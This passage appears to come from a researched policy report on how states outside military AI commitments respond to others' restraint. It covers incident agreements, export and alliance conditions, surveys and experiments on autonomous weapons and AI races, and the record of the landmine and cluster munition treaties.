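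Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use a nuclear treaty of the 1980s to show why arms control would be harder for AI. The treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI, and Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control.

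An agreement on encounters between autonomous systems would avoid part of that problem, because anyone nearby can see whether a drone kept its distance, even without access to its software. The model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres, agreed on ways to communicate ship movements, and arranged regular consultations. CNAS suggests that under a modern version, states could share information about autonomous craft they plan to send into disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents. A state could also begin alone by announcing that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired on. If its rivals adopted the same rule, no autonomous ship would fire first.

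Shared test standards would work differently, because a country with no test programme could copy them without negotiating. But if the standards succeeded, adversaries would have more reliable weapons, and a government would have to decide whether it feared a rival's weapons more when they malfunctioned or when they worked. CNAS also considers marking autonomous vehicles with paint, lights or radio signals, and closing some areas to them. Marking would help only if states had little reason to lie. The most dangerous areas are often those that several states claim, and a government may fear that keeping its vehicles out would weaken its claim.

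Older measures of this kind have a mixed record. India and China fought in the Himalayas in 2020 despite several border agreements. CNAS thinks the agreements probably kept the death toll down, since both armies generally avoided using firearms. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea in 1998 and on air and sea encounters in 2014, but incidents continued.

These measures may work only where states' interests already coincide, and may be hardest to negotiate when relations are worst. CNAS concedes much of this. In the First World War, submarine crews ignored the existing rules on attacking ships because following them meant surfacing and exposing themselves. Horowitz replies that even the United States and China share an interest in avoiding accidental war, and points to their leaders' agreement in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. However,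 the incidents agreement that CNAS suggested in 2021 was still only a proposal when Horowitz returned to it in 2026.

It would also need the rivals to take part, because endorsing states that warned only one another about their drones would prevent few accidents with outsiders. The clearest evidence of success would be an encounter that began to escalate and then stopped because one side had given notice or called the other.

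### Sales, joint operations and markets

Endorsing states could also make restraint a condition for something outsiders want. A supplier could refuse to sell an autonomous weapon unless the buyer accepted legal reviews and limits on its use. An alliance could insist that partners test their systems to a common standard before connecting them. Large economies could restrict access to their markets, as Catalini and colleagues propose. The outsider would then change its conduct to get the benefit, even if it disagreed with the norm.

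A buyer can avoid one supplier's conditions by going to another. Bode and Huelss list weapons with autonomous functions from the United States, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the Netherlands. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) reports that at least 15 armed forces have loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle an area until they find a target and then crash into it. Several suppliers would therefore have to act together for conditions on sales to work, but the Political Declaration no longer mentions exports.

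Joint operations look more promising because an ally cannot easily find a substitute for the United States. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon programme that uses AI to combine information from across the armed forces and speed up commanders' decisions. They say the Pentagon is extending it to important allies. An ally that wants to connect its forces will presumably have to meet American technical requirements, which could include testing and human approval of attacks. Such conditions would reach friendly states outside the shared commitments, but not China or Russia. If a partner first resisted a condition, then accepted it and changed how it used its weapons, that would be evidence of an effect.

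Economic and diplomatic power can also weaken restraint. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes American pressure on allies to loosen their AI rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned other governments that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and also warned against partnerships with authoritarian states. A country that depends on the United States for its defence may find it hard to separate the two warnings.

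### Restraint as a handicap

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, writes mainly about the "regulation sacrifice", the article's term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. On this view, each extra month of speed does more for the country's security than oversight could. Shared commitments might strengthen this belief. If one group of states accepted limits, politicians and companies in a rival state could see a chance to get ahead and argue against similar limits at home. The first group might then fear falling behind and weaken its own limits.

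American politicians and AI companies have often invoked international competition in debates over AI policy. President Trump rescinded the previous administration's order on AI in January 2025, saying its requirements threatened American technological leadership. Senator Ted Cruz said the United States would beat China by out-innovating it, not with "European-style regulations". In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year halt to regulation of AI by US states, but it never became law. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cited international competition in their advice to the government on AI policy.

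Abiri sees something similar in China but admits that the evidence is circumstantial, because Beijing makes policy in private. In 2023, Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, but kept security assessments, algorithm filings and strict content rules. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, thinks China's lenient approach may give its firms a short-term advantage over European and American ones.

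Little of this shows that one group's promise caused another state to loosen its rules. American politicians mostly cited China's ambitions, not other states' restraint. Cruz came closest when he treated European rules as a mistake to avoid. The examples also concern civil AI. The evidence would be stronger if officials from a state outside a military commitment had cited it as a reason to speed up a weapons programme.

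Abiri argues that countries will not become safer by giving up rules to develop AI faster. The case for doing so assumes that a technological lead will last, that rules slow developers down, and that extra speed improves security. But the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. If Abiri is right, states outside the commitments have little to gain by exploiting others' restraint, though they might still try if they mistakenly believe it would help them.

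Abiri also finds Washington reluctant to accept strict limits "absent comparable commitments by adversaries". A commitment that included China would therefore remove part of the argument against restraint, which would remain intact if only America's friends joined.

### Norms made by use

Bode and Huelss think that military practice often establishes a norm before states debate it. Most theories of norm spread assume that the debate comes first, and Bode and Huelss criticise models such as Finnemore and Sikkink's for looking almost entirely at norms that emerge from public debate. Armed forces also create norms when they design weapons, train operators and fight, and they judge a practice largely by whether it works. Bode and Huelss call these standards procedural norms. As more forces follow one, it can come to define what people think is right. Their example is American drone strikes, which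 became routine while their legality was still in dispute. In a 2013 poll, 75% of American voters approved of such strikes.

Bode argues that the same thing has happened to human control. The Political Declaration and the first REAIM document both call for human oversight, but neither specifies how much. Designers have been deciding this in practice since the 1960s, when they began to automate air defence because crews could not react quickly enough to low-flying missiles. Bode (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, describes a study with Tom Watts of 28 air defence systems, which found that decades of such choices had gradually reduced human control. Operators now mainly supervise. They may have nothing to do for a long time and then only seconds to judge a target that a complex system has selected. In Bode's view, these difficulties contributed to the downing of airliners in 1988, 2014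 and 2020, and to two friendly fire incidents during the invasion of Iraq.

Loitering munitions reduce control further. The anti-personnel models that Bode examined can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours, so the person who launches one may not know what it will hit. Most manufacturers say that a human supervises or approves attacks, but many models appear able to attack without approval. The Turkish company STM once advertised an autonomous mode on its Kargu-2. In 2021, a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the weapon without human supervision, but STM insisted that an operator fully controlled its missions. Bode treats the case as a sign of how uncertain human control has become. The case also suggests that the declared norm has some force, since STM felt a need to say that a human was in charge, though it is less clear whether the weapon itself changed.

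In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, a review published by Air University Press, US Navy commander Jason Highley disputes the evidence in a later book by Bode and Huelss. He argues that human failure was the root cause of all five air defence cases, which gives some support to people who want more automation. The book, he says, also ignores the far more numerous times such systems worked. Highley adds that the American Aegis system does only what humans have told it to do, and that they can switch off its automatic modes at any time.

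Highley is right that five failures cannot show how often operators lose control. The point about human error is less damaging, because Bode's complaint is that these systems give people a job they cannot do well in the time available. A bigger problem is that a common practice is not necessarily a norm. In an Asser Institute lecture, Bode argues that public debate has validated reduced control, mostly by ignoring it. But governments may be silent because they approve, have not noticed, or own the same weapons. The theory would be stronger if governments cited older systems to defend new ones, and weaker if they withdrew or redesigned a weapon because its use broke a declared standard.

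Evidence about rivals is especially scarce. The European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* reports that Bode's team cannot directly observe military exercises in Russia and China and relies on public documents, informal conversations and comparisons with similar civilian technology.

If how states use AI does shape the norm, endorsing states can influence outsiders through their own conduct. Bode suggests that they start by specifying the human operator's role, such as catching errors, stopping an attack in an emergency, slowing down a decision or taking responsibility for it. But CNAS warns that a state that proclaims the importance of AI ethics and then uses AI without regard for civilian casualties may damage both the norm and its own credibility, especially if other states say nothing.

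## Experiments and surveys on racing and military AI

Both the game models and the theories about norms depend on how people respond when someone else holds back. Experimenters can test this by changing what participants know about a rival and recording how the participants respond. Several teams have done this for AI races and autonomous weapons, but nearly all varied how threatening the rival looked, and very few varied what it had promised.

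### Race games

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had 338 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About 44% were South African and 11% Polish. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In each round, both companies chose simultaneously between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more points. Each round from the fifth onward had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, compared with the 0.6 to 2.4 points it could earn in a round.

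Choosing Unsafe also put the winner of the race at risk of losing everything. A winner that had chosen it in every round faced the maximum risk, which the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%, and one that had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk. The loser kept its earnings regardless of its choices.

The researchers registered two predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but people chose Unsafe about equally often at both levels. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, but choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how people raced.

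The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that participants tended to copy their rivals. When a participant was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the participant's odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe as if the rival had just played Safe.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead cut a participant's odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. But this result was only just statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for the participant's first move. For participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction. All these patterns came from a search after the planned tests had failed, so a new experiment is needed to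 confirm them. They also don't prove that one move caused the next, because both players' choices depended on everything earlier in the race.

The copying gives some reason to think that restraint could spread between rivals, since Safe moves tended to follow Safe moves. But participants could see their rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk, and neither side could make promises. Governments, by contrast, can read each other's promises but often can't see what their rivals are building.

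The experiment's rules imply what a promise would do, though the experimenters did not test one. Suppose one company binds itself to play Safe in every round, and its rival believes it. The table shows the rival's average earnings in points.

| The rival's plan | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in every round | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | 109 | 102 | 97 |
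| Unsafe in every round | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A rival can win the whole prize at little risk by playing Unsafe once against a company that will never respond. The company that made the promise ends up with fewer than 9 points. It would do better to promise to copy the rival's last move, because a rival that played Unsafe once would then lead for only one round. In the researchers' own model of four simple strategies, starting with Safe and then copying the rival's last move becomes the most common strategy when the maximum risk is 90%.

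This counts against unconditional pledges such as the Political Declaration. But the game exaggerates the problem, because a difference of half a step decides who gets the entire prize and an accident hurts only the company that caused it.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models into the same race, with two to five players. They first tested whether each model understood the game, using 41 questions about things such as the rules, the payoffs and the state of the race. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated their payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic or relabelling its two options could also change its later choices, even though the game was the same.

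Models that played Unsafe about equally often could still respond very differently to a rival's moves. Adding players had no consistent effect. Pham and colleagues limit their findings to the models and prompts they tested and do not treat the models as substitutes for human participants.

### How firm is opposition to autonomous weapons?

Campaigners often cite public opinion as a reason to ban autonomous weapons. They rely partly on the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that forbids methods contrary to the "dictates of public conscience". Voters' views also affect how much a public pledge constrains a leader.

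Carpenter (2013) reported an early survey of Americans in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later experiment, reports that about 55% of respondents opposed the weapons. Veterans and military families opposed them more strongly than the general public, and active-duty troops most of all. In a December 2020 poll of 28 countries, described in Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021), 62% of respondents were opposed, 21% were in favour and the rest were unsure. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned that poll.

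These polls recorded people's first reactions. In a 2016 experiment, Horowitz tested whether opposition to autonomous weapons would persist after people heard arguments for them. He told some participants that the weapons were more effective than other weapons or would protect American troops, and told others that they were no more effective. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. He concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

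In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that the finding did not support such a conclusion. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had tested how opinion changes under the kinds of argument leaders would probably use, and had not tried to measure the public conscience. He also conceded that he had used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit) and that none of his scenarios made autonomous weapons worse than the alternatives. The experiment therefore shows that opposition can weaken, but it did not test how much opposition might grow.

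*Algorithmic Aversion?* tested whether people's preference between human-piloted and autonomous drones changes when they learn how accurate the weapons are. In June 2022, 999 Americans on Prolific read a story about a UN-backed force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. Its commander wanted to attack a suspected training camp in a village, and could use either a drone flown by a human pilot or one that chose its own target. When they had no information about errors, only 7% of participants preferred the autonomous drone.

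Other participants learned how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents. When the two drones were equally accurate, the odds of choosing the autonomous one were about twice as high as with no information. When the piloted drone was slightly less accurate, the odds were about ten times as high as when the two were equally accurate. If those ratios apply directly to the original 7%, support for the autonomous drone rose to about 13% and then to about 60%. A bigger difference in accuracy had no significant further effect, and telling people that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths had no significant effect either.

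The autonomous drone started at a disadvantage partly because people expected it to make more mistakes. In a separate survey, 300 Americans put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one, on average. People who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone, so accuracy was not their only concern.

The story did not mention another country's weapons or promises. But the result suggests that the testing the Political Declaration calls for could also make a ban on autonomous weapons harder to win, because voters may become more willing to let their armies use these weapons if testing makes them more accurate.

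Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues' *Mind over Metal* describes a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The researchers varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to the risk, and Chinese respondents were the most supportive of using autonomous weapons overall. The kind of enemy made no significant difference. This tested one sort of threat, but the researchers did not tell respondents whether the enemy had autonomous weapons or had promised not to use them.

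*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments with Americans that varied how much an AI system did without human help. They measured support for using force, trust in the system, and how much people blamed drone operators when a mistake killed civilians. The experiments did not cover the behaviour of other states.

### When other countries build the weapons

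*AI on the Battlefield?*, a 2025 study of 2,500 Americans, varied what respondents knew about other countries and found that they became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons when they learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. A Gallup poll from the same year points in a similar direction. It found that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed when the question supposed that another country was working on them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Horowitz, quoted in the Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, says that people's moral qualms go away when adversaries are already developing and deploying the weapons.

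The 2025 study interprets its result as security concerns overriding a taboo. That explains the response to rivals better than the response to allies, whose weapons pose much less of a threat. People may also treat other countries' behaviour as a sign that a weapon is useful or acceptable. If so, news that allies had given up autonomous weapons might reduce support for the weapons, but the experiment did not test this.

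Competition from other countries did not affect Americans' support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can want to match a rival's weapons and still want limits on both sides, as in a trust dilemma. The study is therefore mildly encouraging for shared commitments.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an older experiment in which some Americans read one of three short articles about an AI arms race between the U.S. and China. One article made a nationalist argument. The experiment varied the arguments people read but not China's conduct or promises.

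In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) studied threat with a survey rather than an experiment. In January 2026, they surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate it was for armed forces to use AI in six ways, ranging from finding supply routes in satellite images to an automatic defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

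People in every country gave the automatic defence system the lowest rating, but its average fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. An offensive weapon would probably have scored lower. People who thought machines should never make life-and-death decisions were more likely to reject this system, but this belief hardly predicted support for military AI as a whole. A pledge about fully autonomous weapons may therefore have more public support than the much broader Political Declaration.

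In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more also tended to support military AI more. The relationship was weak, and moving from complete trust to complete distrust was associated with an increase in support of at most 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. Trust in China had no clear relationship with support in any of the nine countries.

Two of the survey's findings contradicted the researchers' predictions. People with more confidence in international rules supported military AI slightly more, so they apparently do not see such rules as a substitute for it. People who saw greater risks in AI also supported its military use slightly more. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may fear AI because it is powerful and want their own army to have it because they expect other states to build it.

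That second finding makes it less certain that joint declarations about the dangers of AI will encourage restraint. People who become more worried might want limits, or might want their own country to arm first. The survey does not show which reaction is more common, because it only compared people with different views at one point in time. It also left out Russia, Israel, India, South Korea and Turkey, which all matter in the development of military AI, and Ukraine, where people have experienced the use of these weapons.

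### What kind of rules do people want?

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to make people safer or to promote innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. These features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices. Respondents considered AI at work, in policing and in war.

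Respondents chose proposals to improve safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals to promote innovation. They also favored international rules over national ones, but only by about 3 points. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg compare this split with research on trade and the environment, where people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position. The split could be a problem for shared commitments, since the United States and China are the two countries whose restraint would matter most. But the national results combine all three areas of AI. On average, people preferred international rules more strongly for war than for work or policing, so Chinese respondents may not want purely national rules for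 weapons.

The proposals also did not specify which countries would take part, so some American respondents may have imagined a rule that left out China while others imagined one that bound both countries. The experiment therefore does not test the effect of a rival's commitment or a rival's threat.

In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv came closest to testing the effect of other states' commitments. In the summer of 2024, they showed pairs of international proposals to 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China. The proposals differed in how many countries were participating (40, 80, 120 or 160), who had led the drafting, how they would be enforced and what they covered. Autonomous weapons were one of the possible subjects.

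People most preferred proposals with broad participation, which fits the idea that a commitment becomes more attractive as more states join. They also liked UN leadership and some means of enforcement. These preferences could matter for the American-drafted Political Declaration, though people may judge a military statement differently from a treaty on data or jobs.

However, the experiment varied only the number of countries, so a group of 80 could include both China and Russia or neither. Respondents also judged the proposals without saying whether their own country should give up a weapon. They might like a widely supported agreement because it seems fair or effective but still want their army to keep its drones.

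Weapons and job losses were the most common concerns when respondents ranked the risks of AI, but proposals to protect personal data were more popular than proposals about weapons. Gallego and colleagues tentatively suggest that people may think regulation works better for data.

Surveys of Americans show a similar mix of competitiveness and caution. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of Americans called it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI. In Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle's *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), a RAND survey of 2,000 Americans, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. Yet when asked whom they would trust most to manage very capable AI, respondents most often answered "none of the above", and they chose public-private and multinational partnerships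 more often than the US government.

People who worried more about Chinese dominance were more likely to trust the US government or private firms, but their worry had no significant relationship with trust in a multinational partnership. This roughly matches the 2025 battlefield study, in which concern about a rival did not seem to reduce support for working with other countries. However, a partnership that runs AI systems is quite different from a pledge about weapons, and respondents could have imagined a partnership made up entirely of American allies.

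Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* covers restraint by one country alone. In April 2026, a majority of American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result, so many are apparently willing to accept some competitive risk, at least in principle. But the question was about AI in general, and the Gallup results suggest that people may answer differently when they think about weapons.

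In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 Americans about a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Respondents first received arguments for and against the treaty, including that a country that ruled out these weapons could give an advantage to enemies that used them. According to CISSM, a research centre at the university, 74% wanted the United States to work towards such a treaty, down from 81% the year before. Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answers.

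These results show what people might think after a short debate, which most voters never have. The survey also drew on online panels that people choose to join, and the questionnaire in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a response rate of 7.9%. Weighting the answers by age, education and party can correct for some differences between these volunteers and other Americans, but not for an unusual interest in politics. The treaty in the question also included an enforcement agency, which no existing military AI declaration has.

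### What a direct test would look like

None of these studies tested whether people want their own country to hold back when told that a particular ally or rival has signed a military AI commitment. There seems to be no published experiment that does this, whether with the public, defence officials or military officers. Carpenter's survey included active-duty troops, but it measured their opinion of the weapons, not their response to another country's commitment.

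Such an experiment would be simple to design. Researchers could tell one group of Americans that China had promised to keep humans in control of its weapons, a second that China had refused, and a third nothing, then ask each group whether the United States should deploy an autonomous weapon. A fourth group could be told that China had made the promise and also accepted inspections, which would show whether people respond to any promise or only to one that can be checked.

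A second experiment could test whether public pledges constrain the governments that make them. All participants would read that their government had deployed an autonomous weapon, but only half would learn that it had earlier promised not to. If the promise made people angrier, that would support Patell and Guest's idea that a public pledge can constrain a leader. The researchers could then tell participants that a rival had broken the same promise first, to see whether the anger disappeared.

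Even these experiments would measure only citizens' reactions, and a government may respond differently. Voters can make a weapon politically risky, but they seldom decide which weapons an army buys. Horowitz points out that most people know little about foreign policy and that leaders shape their opinions. Public support for a weapon may therefore result from a government's decision to build it. Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out, so their opinions probably constrain the government less. Some may also be careful about what they tell a pollster.

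Experiments with students and online participants are most useful for finding out whether a tendency exists. If people copy a rival's unsafe move even in a simple game, it makes sense to look for the same behaviour in defence ministries. The size of the effect is much harder to generalise to governments. A participant decides alone, sees the rival's choice immediately, and risks only a small payment. A government has competing departments and incomplete intelligence, and may have to live with a weapons programme for decades. Advisers might stop a leader from reacting hastily, or an arms company might lobby for a faster race, so it is unclear whether the effect would be smaller or larger in governments than in the laboratory.

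In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, respondents with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other people did, but did not differ significantly on whether rules should be national or international. This is limited evidence of how elites differ from everyone else. These respondents resemble senior officials in some ways, but most have never had responsibility for a country's defence.

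Language models are even cheaper, and Pham and colleagues cite work that recommends them mainly for pilot studies. Researchers could use them to find confusing instructions or mistakes in a game before paying human participants. The models' predictions about governments deserve much less trust. A model can write a convincing account of how Beijing would respond to an American pledge because it was trained on published commentary, but its training data probably includes very little of what Chinese planners tell one another in private.

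## What earlier weapons agreements did to states outside them

Governments have had decades to respond to other states' promises about weapons, and their conduct is better evidence than surveys of citizens. The longest record is for anti-personnel landmines, which explode when someone steps on or comes near them. Members of the 1997 Ottawa Convention promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines. They must also destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten.

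Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines first tried the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where the consensus rule let the heaviest users of mines block it. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited governments in October 1996 to return fourteen months later to sign a finished treaty. His approach quickly produced a complete ban, but without the United States, Russia or China. The Ottawa Treaty now has 162 members.

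### What outsiders did about landmines

Much of the evidence about states outside the Mine Ban Treaty comes from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). The campaign pushed for the treaty and now tracks how states behave, using public documents, news reports, photographs and local contacts. The table gives its findings on the three big military powers outside the treaty. These findings predate the change in American policy in December 2025.

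| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Renounced in 2022 | Active, including new types | None known at present, but no promise to stop |
| Exports | Halted in 1992, resumed in 2024 for Ukraine | Formal halt | Formal halt |
| Stockpile | 3 million | 26.5 million | "Less than" 5 million |
| Reported use, mid-2024 to October 2025 | None | Extensive, in Ukraine | None |

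More than 50 states once made anti-personnel mines, and as many as 40 have stopped. Most of those joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped without joining. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines still lists twelve states outside the treaty as producers, mainly because they have not promised to stop. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be making or developing mines now. Some of the others may not be making mines because they already have enough.

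Trade fell further than production. From 1999, when the campaign began reporting, through 2023, it never conclusively documented one state transferring these mines to another. By then, nine states outside the treaty had formally halted exports. Iran is probably an exception. It claims to have stopped exporting in 1997, but deminers in Afghanistan later found many hundreds of Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000, and in August 2025 Iran's defence ministry was advertising two types for export.

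The fall in outsiders' estimated stockpiles may be mostly a correction to the estimate for China. In 1999 the campaign estimated that outsiders held 160 million mines, and it now thinks the total may be below 50 million. It had once put China's stock alone at 110 million, but in 2014 China told it that the figure was under 5 million, which accounts for about 105 million of the 110 million drop. China has destroyed some old mines, but the campaign does not know how China arrived at its figure. Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

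The landmine treaty has had the least effect on warring states outside it. Myanmar's armed forces have laid mines every year since the anti-landmine campaign's first report. Russian forces have used at least 13 types of mine in Ukraine since February 2022, some with factory markings as recent as 2021. The Associated Press's *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, including 1,891 in Myanmar. But that total is a poor measure of new mine use. In Syria, for example, casualties rose by more than half because people were returning home to land that was already dangerous.

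### How much did the treaty cause?

Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with the drop in production and the virtual end of transfers. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines attributes the end of the trade to its own movement and the stigma the treaty created. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign, so the two judgements are not independent. The campaign also does not test other explanations in its report.

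The Mine Ban Treaty cannot have led the United States to stop exporting anti-personnel mines, though it may have helped to keep the halt in place. The United States halted these exports in October 1992, the same month in which six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and five years before states signed the treaty.

Exporters also lost most of their customers once some 160 countries had promised not to buy mines. That loss would also be an effect of the treaty, but it lasts only until a buyer appears. In 2024, the United States sent mines to Ukraine at Ukraine's request, even though Ukraine was a treaty member and the Biden administration had promised in 2022 not to transfer any. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern, but the norm did not stop the transfer.

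Whether a state was at war could explain much of the pattern of use. Russia was fighting a large land war during the period in the table, while the United States and China were not, so they gave up little by showing restraint.

American policy offers a better test, because it changed several times while the treaty stayed the same. President Obama barred American forces from using the mines outside the Korean Peninsula. In 2020, the White House cancelled that policy, arguing that it could put troops at a "severe disadvantage". President Biden restored the limits in 2022, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo reversing them in December 2025. According to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, Hegseth wanted a new policy within 90 days that would lift the geographic limits.

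The Ottawa Convention cannot by itself explain American restraint on landmines, since that restraint depended on who was president. But it did influence what the restraint covered. Biden's policy promised that, outside Korea, the United States would not help anyone do what the convention prohibits. The United States was using a treaty it had refused to join as the standard for its own conduct, which is fairly good evidence that the treaty influenced a state outside it.

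A weaker agreement had a more lasting effect on US policy. When the Department of Defense dropped Obama's limits on landmines in 2020, it kept to a CCW protocol that the United States had joined, which restricts how armies use and transfer mines but does not ban them. Russia has mined large parts of Ukraine even though it belongs to the same protocol.

States outside the treaty have changed their trade more than what they say at the United Nations. The General Assembly votes each year on a resolution supporting the treaty, and more than a dozen countries voted for the resolution before they joined the treaty. But thirteen outsiders abstained year after year. In 2024, Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea repeated that they shared the treaty's humanitarian aims but had special security needs. Governments that give such explanations are acknowledging a norm, but they can apparently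 do this for decades without changing their policy. Russia, which had long abstained, cast the only vote against the resolution in 2024.

### Members that left

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia. In March 2025, the defence ministers of the Baltic states and Poland said that military threats from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated that they will start producing mines. Ukraine could not legally leave during a war, so in July 2025 it declared the treaty suspended, which the treaty does not allow either.

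For years, these five countries practised one-sided restraint next to a large military power, Russia, which did not follow their example. By 2015, when all five were treaty members, Russian engineers were developing a new anti-personnel mine, the POM-3. Russia's conduct eventually led the five to change their own policy.

The armed forces of at least three of the five countries had not thought they needed mines. In January 2024, Latvia's commander said his forces had far more efficient weapons, that mines did little against mechanised infantry, and that minefields needed watching around the clock. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could be defended without leaving the treaty. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they did not consider mines a critical capability and had adapted to doing without them.

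Ministers may have learned something from the fighting in Ukraine that those assessments missed. They may also have wanted to reassure voters or warn Moscow. Either way, the treaty did not hold under a serious threat, even in countries whose commanders had recently thought they could accept it, which is a bad sign for limits on weapons that commanders want more.

The departures drew complaints, as the idea of a norm cascade would predict. At least 22 members and the group of African states objected, and the UN Secretary-General said he was "gravely concerned". But the International Campaign to Ban Landmines considers the public reaction of other members "relatively muted", and no one persuaded any of the five to stay. Public promises were also a poor guide to what states would do. In October 2024, Finland joined its Nordic neighbours in reaffirming their commitment to the treaty, and six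 months later its prime minister announced that it was preparing to leave.

The treaty required six months' notice of each departure, so Russia and everyone else had warning, and the five states remained bound in the meantime. A state that abandons a non-binding commitment on AI has no legal duty to give notice.

### Cluster munitions and blinding lasers

Cluster munitions scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. A 2008 treaty bans them, but the United States, Russia and China have again not joined. Russia has used them in Ukraine, and the Biden administration sent them to Kyiv. MAG (2026), a mine-clearance charity, reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, nearly 240% more than the year before. Lithuania left this treaty too, in March 2025.

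The stigma attached to anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions may have influenced companies more than armies. Singapore has not joined the treaty banning either weapon, and its government still argues that a blanket ban may be counterproductive. Yet in 2015 Singapore Technologies Engineering, which has links to the government, said it no longer designed, made or sold anti-personnel mines. The Dutch peace group PAX reported that the company had also stopped making cluster munitions. A company that needs foreign customers and investors may care about a treaty its own government has not joined.

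Blinding lasers are the usual example of a weapon banned early. In 1995, before any army had fielded them widely, the CCW's parties adopted a protocol against lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The United States, Russia and China all joined. Armies have not since used such weapons on any scale, but the protocol may be only a small part of the reason, because an army that can see a soldier well enough to blind him can usually shoot him instead.

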